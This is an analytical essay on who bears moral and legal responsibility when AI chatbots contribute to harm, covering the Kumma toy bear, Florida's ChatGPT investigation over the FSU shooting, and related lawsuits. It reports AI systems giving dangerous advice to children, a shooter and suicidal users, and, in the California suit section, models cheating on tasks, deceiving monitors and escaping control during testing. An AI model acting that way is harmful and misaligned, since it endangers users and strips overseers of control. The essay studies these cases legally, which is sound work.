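Danaher came to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His 2022 paper concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when two patients need the only ventilator. People can pretend that the choice was easy, bear the burden of having made it, or delegate it to someone else, who then bears the burden. A machine can make the choice without suffering for it. Danaher argues that delegating to a machine is sometimes worthwhile for this reason, even though it leaves no one responsible for the choice.

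Somebody still has to decide how the machine will choose between the patients, so part of the burden may only move from the doctor to the designer. The argument also doesn't excuse FoloToy, because its bear faced no tragic choice about whether to tell a small child where the knives are. The bear could have changed the subject, and nobody would have been worse off.

### Who is responsible for the bear's answer?

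Suppose that in early November 2025 a five-year-old asks the talking bear Kumma where the knives are, goes to the drawer it names, and cuts their hand. The parties who might be responsible differ in what they controlled, what they knew or could easily have found out, what their role required, and what they gained.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Role | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained the model and could cut off FoloToy's access | Knew that its safeguards were imperfect | Supplies a general model that children under 13 may not use | Payment for use of the model |
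| FoloToy | Chose the default model and could add instructions and filters | Could have found the answer by asking | Makes toys | Sales at $99 a bear |
| A shop | Could decline to stock the bear | Little before PIRG's report | Sells toys to families | A margin on each sale |
| The parents | Could move the knives or take the bear away | Knew where the knives were, but not what the bear would say | Care for the child | A child with something to do |
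| The child | Asked the question | Little or none | None that bears on safety | Fun |

FoloToy deserves the most blame because it decided to put a chatbot in a stuffed animal, was best placed to stop the answer, and was responsible for checking the toy. On the known facts, its fault looks like Cora's, a failure to test. If its staff had heard the answer and sold the bear anyway, its fault would be like Ben's.

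OpenAI is harder to judge. The sentence about the drawer would be harmless in most GPT-4o conversations, so OpenAI was not at fault for training a model that can produce it. The company is more open to criticism for supplying a toymaker while barring young children from its own products. A usage policy transfers a duty only if the other party can carry it out and somebody checks that it does. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report, which suggests that it could also have questioned FoloToy before any child had the bear. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what it knew about FoloToy's business, but any blame it deserves does not reduce FoloToy's.

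The shop could have tested the bear, but few people expect a shopkeeper to spend an hour testing a stuffed animal. But a shop that kept selling old stock after November 13, knowing about the report, would share the blame.

The parents' duty concerns the knives more than the bear. A parent who keeps sharp knives within a five-year-old's reach takes a familiar risk, and may deserve some blame for it. But the parents had reason to assume that a company selling a teddy bear had made it fit for children, and the bear's answer may have given the child a reason to open a previously ignored drawer. The child helped to cause the injury but is not to blame for it.

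Benefit works differently from the other three tests. Gaining from a toy doesn't make someone guilty of the harm it causes. A grandmother who enjoys watching a child play with it isn't to blame just for that if the child gets hurt. Benefit matters more in deciding who should pay for precautions, and for medical care when precautions fail. It seems fair that a company that keeps the profits should also cover the losses, even when it isn't much to blame.

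None of this assigns each party a percentage of the blame. If Kiener is right, one party's blame doesn't reduce another's, so FoloToy is just as much at fault whether or not the parents were careless. Shares of a bill do have to add up to the whole, but a court that orders FoloToy to pay 70% of the bill hasn't found the company 70% guilty.

### How the division changes

In one variation, OpenAI supplies a filter that catches questions about dangerous objects, and FoloToy switches it off because it keeps stopping the bear from talking about pirates' swords. FoloToy now knows about the danger, so removing the filter is reckless unless FoloToy replaces it with something as good. OpenAI is less responsible in this case, provided that it explained what the filter was for. It would be more responsible if it could see that a toy company had turned off a child-safety filter and did nothing.

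Next, suppose an adult spends an hour persuading the bear to play a burglar describing a kitchen, until it mentions the drawer. The adult chose this outcome and understood it, so they are mostly responsible. Hilbert likewise asks whether a user has bypassed reasonable safeguards. If the user is a ten-year-old who wants to frighten a younger sister, the company is partly responsible, because a toymaker should expect mischief from ten-year-olds. A four-year-old who asks the same question twenty times hasn't bypassed a reasonable safeguard, because small children repeat themselves and a toy's safeguards should withstand that.

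If the developer lets anyone download the model's weights, it can no longer see who uses the model or suspend a careless customer. Its responsibility then rests almost wholly on the decision to release the model: what it tested beforehand, what dangers it disclosed, and whether the benefits justified giving up control for good. A toymaker that runs the model on its own computers can retrain it, and no supplier can change it without notice, so the toymaker has less excuse for a dangerous answer than FoloToy had.

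A parent could even become the deployer. If a father downloads a modified model from a stranger and installs it in his daughter's bear, he takes over FoloToy's job, including the duty to test the model. The PIRG tester who switched Kumma to Mistral Large took on a little of that role, but FoloToy had offered that model as an option, and customers may fairly assume that every option a toymaker offers is safe for children.

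The stranger who modified the model may be impossible to find. Leibo and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with agents built on open-source code from contributors all over the world, when it may be impossible to trace any one person. They propose giving each AI agent a stable address, for instance in an official register or a cryptographic identity system, so that people harmed by it have something to take action against. This would help with an agent that holds money. For the bear, a record of who had altered the model would help more, because that person may be seriously at fault, even if they are hard to find.

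### What is left over

In the case of Kumma, very little responsibility remains unassigned. Outsiders can't tell which people at FoloToy should have asked about knives, or what anyone at OpenAI knew about the toy, but an investigator with access to both companies could probably establish most of these missing facts.

There would be a real gap in responsibility only if the company had been more careful. A careful company might tell the model that its listeners are small children, add filters, test the bear for months with child psychologists, and sell it because it does lonely children some good. A child might then use a nonsense word that happens to get past all these safeguards, and the bear might name the drawer. The parents would want someone to blame, and there might be no one. The company would still owe them an explanation and probably the cost of the stitches. It would also now know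 about the nonsense word, so it wouldn't have the same excuse if the bear gave that answer to another child.

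## How does the law treat a chatbot's part in a crime or a death?

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say Phoenix Ikner, who is awaiting trial for the shooting, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for information that he used to plan it.

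### The case against OpenAI, and the replies

According to Uthmeier's account of the chat logs in the Los Angeles Times' *Florida’s attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, prosecutors believe that ChatGPT advised Ikner on weapons and on when and where he would find the most people. Uthmeier said that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". He conceded that ChatGPT is not a person and that the investigation was in "uncharted territory".

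OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and that it had not encouraged anything illegal.

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, Brown defends OpenAI by arguing that people ask how a gun works because they hunt, and ask about past shootings because they fear another. Ikner also asked ChatGPT for help with homework, exercise and dating. One victim's widow, who is suing OpenAI, acknowledges in her complaint that ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice referred him to a suicide hotline. Brown adds that if companies could be liable for murder, they would report anyone who asked about guns or mental health, and the police would waste time on innocent people.

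The questions look worse in sequence, though each may well look innocent by itself. WLRN's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* lists questions that the authorities say Ikner asked shortly before the attack: how many victims it takes to get media coverage, then about a number of victims at his own university, and also when the student union would be busiest. A person who heard all this from one stranger would probably be alarmed. Brown answers that nobody has shown that the questions came in one session, or that ChatGPT remembered the earlier ones. Florida has since alleged that ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default from 2024. If so, the model may have had access to more of the history than Brown assumes, but confirming that would require the logs.

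Her point that the information was public works better as an argument about causation than about blame. Ikner could probably have found it elsewhere, so the shooting might have happened without ChatGPT. But a man who knowingly tells a killer when a building will be full is still to blame, even if anyone could look that up.

Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist interviewed by WLRN, compares OpenAI to a carmaker, which nobody blames when a driver commits manslaughter. Unlike a car, which has no information about its driver's plans, ChatGPT had Ikner's questions.

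### Whose guilty mind?

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on the rule that anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the person who commits it. The announcement doesn't mention the helper's state of mind. Florida's standard jury instructions require the helper to have a conscious intent that the crime take place, and the *Model Penal Code* likewise requires the purpose of promoting it, so a librarian who helps a bank robber find a floor plan is not his accomplice if she thinks he is an architect.

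So even a person at the other end of the screen would not automatically be guilty of murder. Prosecutors would have to prove that this person knew what Ikner was planning and intended to help him. Jurors could infer this from the person's answers, since people who give advice usually have some idea what it is for. They can't safely infer the same from a chatbot's answers, because it is disputed whether a chatbot understands or wants anything. By imagining a person in the chatbot's place, Uthmeier adds a mind that could be guilty, which is missing from the actual case.

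So prosecutors can either look for a guilty mind inside the company or ask the legislature to change the rule.

American courts usually convict a company by attributing to it a crime that an employee committed on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. As far as is publicly known, nobody at OpenAI had read Ikner's conversations before the shooting, let alone wanted him to succeed. Some courts have also added together what different employees knew. A company may then be found to have known something alarming even if each employee knew only one harmless fact, but combining their knowledge doesn't show that anyone wanted to kill.

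The subpoena suggests that Florida is looking for decisions made by people at OpenAI. It demands the company's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show that managers knew of a danger and ignored it, as Ben the toymaker did. That wouldn't make them accomplices to murder, but it might support a charge of manslaughter, which in Florida covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". Prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that the company helped cause the deaths, even though the gunman chose to kill.

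Eugene Volokh, an expert on free speech law, told WLRN that the attorney general would have a hard time proving criminal liability. A 2023 civil case supports his view. The US Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the Islamic State off its platform, because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation. But Twitter only carried messages that other people had written, whereas ChatGPT generated its answers to Ikner.

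### A proposed crime for companies

On September 8, 2026, Uthmeier proposed a new law. He argued that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but the corporation that designed and trained it can be, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The law would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime. Penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

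WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported at the time that nobody had drafted the bill, and Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge or intent would make a company guilty. That omission matters more than the list of penalties. If prosecutors had to prove that managers knew their chatbot was helping criminals and did nothing, the law would punish something close to recklessness. If they had to prove only that the chatbot helped, a company that had tested its product for months would be as guilty as one that had never tested it. Legislatures do create crimes that require no guilty mind, but most are minor offences with modest fines. The word "distributes" could also cover a toymaker that puts another company's model in a teddy bear.

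Florida's legislature won't consider a bill before its regular session in March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session. The state had announced no charges against OpenAI by early December 2026, but it had added a second case to its investigation, in which a man accused of killing two University of South Florida students had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

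The investigation may now help Ikner. WTXL's *HAPPENING NOW: Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* describes a hearing on December 1 about his lawyers' request for the state's files on ChatGPT, including anything relevant to his guilt or penalty. His trial is due to begin on June 8, 2027, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. They may find it awkward to argue both that a chatbot gave a killer significant help and that he deserves the heaviest sentence. The two claims are consistent if, as Kiener holds, one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. But the mock jurors who had to divide 100% of the fault suggest that a real jury may not see it that way.

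Other prosecutors have asked for safeguards instead of threatening charges. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that 21 of them wrote to AI companies on December 3. They want chatbots to switch to a crisis procedure when a user combines an interest in guns with violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user claims to be role-playing. They also want people to review the riskiest conversations and refer serious threats to the police. With that review in place, a company's staff would sometimes know about a planned crime, knowledge that seems to be missing in Ikner's case.

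### How civil law avoids the machine's mind

In a civil case, an injured person usually wants money or a safer product, and most of the available claims don't require proof that anyone meant to cause the injury.

| Claim | What the injured person must show | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than ordinary users expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Usually nobody's |
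| Failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew about or should have known about | The maker's |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm followed | The company's, judged by what it should have known |
| Agency | Somebody acting for the company did wrong in the course of the work | The agent's, if the wrong requires one |

If a child cuts a hand after talking to Kumma, the parents could claim defective design without having to show that GPT-4o understood what knives do. They could point out that few people expect a teddy bear to tell a child where to find knives, and that Curio's rocket refused to answer most such questions, which suggests a safer design was feasible. They could also claim that FoloToy should have warned them.

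Warnings are less useful in a case like the Florida State University shooting, because a warning protects the person who reads it, and the people who died weren't the ones using ChatGPT.

Under the law of agency, a pizza company must pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, however carefully the company chose and trained the driver. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because it isn't clear that a program can be careless. Courts can reach much the same result more directly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

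Strict liability for a defective design, which doesn't depend on carelessness, generally covers products and not services or ideas. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. Parents suing over Kumma would have an easier time, because a stuffed bear is clearly a product.

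### Garcia and Raine

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of these claims. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward.

Lawyers disagree about whether the judge ruled that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* states that she left the question open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) states that she ruled it was one. The ruling partly supports both readings. The judge treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not about ideas or expressions within it. She was also deciding only whether the case could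 continue, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

In June 2026 a California judge made a similar distinction between design and content when she upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a young user. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the court found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the user regardless of the content shown. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot. An endless feed can keep a teenager awake whatever it shows, but Kumma's answer about knives is dangerous only because of its content. A careful lawyer would therefore base a claim on FoloToy's missing filter or its failure to tell the model about children, and use the answer only as evidence.

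Companies have two further defences. The first is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. But a chatbot writes its own answers, and this defence is very unlikely to succeed, according to National Law Review. The second is the constitutional right to free speech. In *Garcia*, the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

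Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan to act on them. OpenAI denies liability and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, says that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. A user's conduct can reduce or defeat a claim, but it seems hard to argue that Adam's use was unforeseeable, because unhappy teenagers will confide in a chatbot that responds to them, and OpenAI acknowledged in the month it was sued that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

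The Raines' case is now one of twelve that a court in San Francisco is handling together. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the others claim that OpenAI was automatically negligent because it broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. For these claims, the families would have to find someone who acted deliberately, a problem that civil law otherwise avoids. The claims of defective design in the same cases don't require such a person.

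A civil claim can also go ahead when a criminal case fails. In North Carolina, prosecutors dropped an attempted murder charge against Cheryl Gates for lack of evidence. Her husband James is now suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped her plan to poison him. He has to show only that his account is more likely true than not.

### The suits over the Florida shooting

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Battery differs from the other claims because it normally requires an intentional act. She alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat, which would be stupidity or its maker's carelessness rather than malice.

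OpenAI has made three main arguments. The first is that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports the other two, that OpenAI isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The first argument may depend on what counts as knowing. Perhaps no employee knew, but Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built a system to detect the danger and alert a person.

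Florida's own civil suit, filed on June 1, has ten counts and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review, and that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it wasn't. Many of these allegations come from news articles and other people's lawsuits.

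Florida's civil complaint seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its law on unfair and deceptive trade, but the state may not have to prove bad intent. The law counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A manager who honestly believed ChatGPT was safe could therefore commit a willful violation, although a criminal court would call the same state of mind negligence at most.

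Parts of the defective design claim are less convincing. Florida has to identify a reasonable alternative design, but one of its suggestions, a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" described in the complaint, only restates the goal. Its suggestion that OpenAI should have followed its own scientists' advice on testing is more useful, because a court can find out what they recommended and what it would have cost.

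### California and the other states

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable users in serious danger. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

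California's suit of November 16 concerns OpenAI's testing rather than its chatbot's conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the break-in at Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance through its testing. A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants court orders, OpenAI's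 profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors", words that would describe a guilty mind in a person. But neither of the suit's claims depends on whether the models have such a mind. Neighbours can complain about a hole in a zoo's fence without showing that the tiger meant to escape. OpenAI replied in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, it might affect what a fair penalty would be, but it also means the problem was foreseeable.

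Most of these cases have produced few rulings, and the table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Case | What a court has decided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Design and warning claims could proceed | Settled |
| *Raine* and eleven others | The cases should be handled together | Pending; no reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | The federal suit can continue alongside one for his mother's estate | Pending |
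| Florida State University victims | No reported ruling on liability | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended claims |
| Florida's civil suit | No reported ruling on liability | In September the state asked for a temporary injunction |
| Eight other states | No reported ruling on liability | Filed in October |
| California | Nothing yet | Filed in November |

The ruling in the Soelberg case was procedural. OpenAI had argued that two suits over the same deaths were improper, but the judge disagreed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the son's suicide by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused the mother's death that way. In the most recent filing in the Florida State University cases, reported on November 25 by Mathur-Ashton (2026)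 in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, OpenAI argues that established law doesn't recognise the victims' claims. Florida has requested an injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*.

### Laws that rule out blaming the machine

After the break-in, OpenAI warned that capable agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company couldn't use that as a defence if it were sued for damages in California, where Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law comes close to Hilbert's view that a machine's autonomy never breaks the chain of responsibility, though it only limits what a defendant may argue in court.

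The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in 2025, cite the law in a suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI is liable however "spiteful, uncontrolled, rebellious, free-spirited, libertine, stochastic, or autonomous" its creation may be. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT he used was no longer available.

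The list covers both evil and stupid machines, but it makes the law sound stronger than it is. Assembly Bill 316 removes one defence and doesn't make anyone liable. A company can still argue that its product did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the Florida cases were in California, OpenAI could still argue that it could not have known what Ikner planned.

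The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further and settles the argument about products by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took every care. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, which matters when the alleged harm comes from conversation. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Each member country has to write it into its own law.

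Suppose FoloToy sells a new bear in France in 2027, and it tells a child which drawer holds the knives. The child then gets hurt. The court would ask whether the bear was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of the children it was made for. FoloToy is in Singapore, so the family could claim against the company that imported the bear into the EU. They might also claim against the model's developer, because the directive treats a digital service that a product needs to work as a component, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the product's maker. If the case is too technical for the family to prove that the bear was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the court can presume either one once they show that it is likely, much as Hilbert proposed.

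A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has excluded that defence. The defence probably wouldn't protect the careful toymaker whose bear went wrong when a child used a nonsense word, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether this company did, and existing methods could have found the word. The family would get compensation even if no one was at fault.

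The European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own rules.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, offered a general theory of this approach in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Legal liability often depends on what someone intended. Today's AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by having a program do what its staff could not lawfully do. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold AI programs to objective standards, which in practice means holding the people who design, deploy and use them to those standards.

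They describe two ways to do this. The law can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Or it can ignore intention and require a standard of conduct, as it does with a driver who honestly didn't see the red light.

A court applying the second method to the Florida shooting would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to make ChatGPT recognise signs of a planned attack. A jury could answer that with evidence about tests, filters and the cost of improving them. Under the first method, the court would ask what a sensible person who gave the same answers would have realised, and treat ChatGPT as having realised it. This is close to Uthmeier's remark about a person at the other end of the screen, and it has the same weakness. Realising that a man may be planning a murder is different from wanting him to commit it, so a court that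 attributed both to ChatGPT would be treating carelessness as complicity. It is also unclear whether the imaginary person should remember every earlier conversation or only the latest one.

Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. Objective standards work well for compensation, because victims need it whether or not the damage was deliberate. They are harder to justify as grounds for a murder conviction, which is supposed to reflect what the defendant deserves.

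### Punishing or recognising the machine

Other scholars would attribute intention to the machine itself, as *The Phantom Agent* proposes for some purposes. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, went further in 2010 and argued that an AI system could commit a crime. Courts already convict companies, which have no bodies or feelings, and he thought a program could also meet the formal requirements of an act and a mental state such as knowledge. A court could then delete the program instead of sentencing it to death, or take it out of use for a time instead of imprisoning it.

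If a court deleted ChatGPT, OpenAI and its users would bear the loss, so the punishment would in effect be a fine on the company plus a symbolic public act. In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined proposals to punish AI and allowed that doing so might express condemnation and deter its makers. But they concluded that modest changes to the law that governs people would serve the same purposes with fewer drawbacks.

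The law could recognise AI systems as legal persons without punishing them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. In 2024 Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly for safety, because a system with something to lose has less reason to attack people. A system with property could also pay for the harm it did, but ChatGPT has no property, while the companies behind it have ample assets.

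Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, along with animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

These bans would change little in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because the families and states are suing companies and people, not chatbots. They also don't settle whether a machine could ever deserve blame, because legislatures can give legal personhood to a company or withhold it from a chimpanzee for practical reasons. Their main use may be to stop a company from shifting liability to its chatbot, which nobody seems to have tried yet. If the law recognised the chatbot as a person, the company could leave it with no money and tell injured families to seek damages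 from it.
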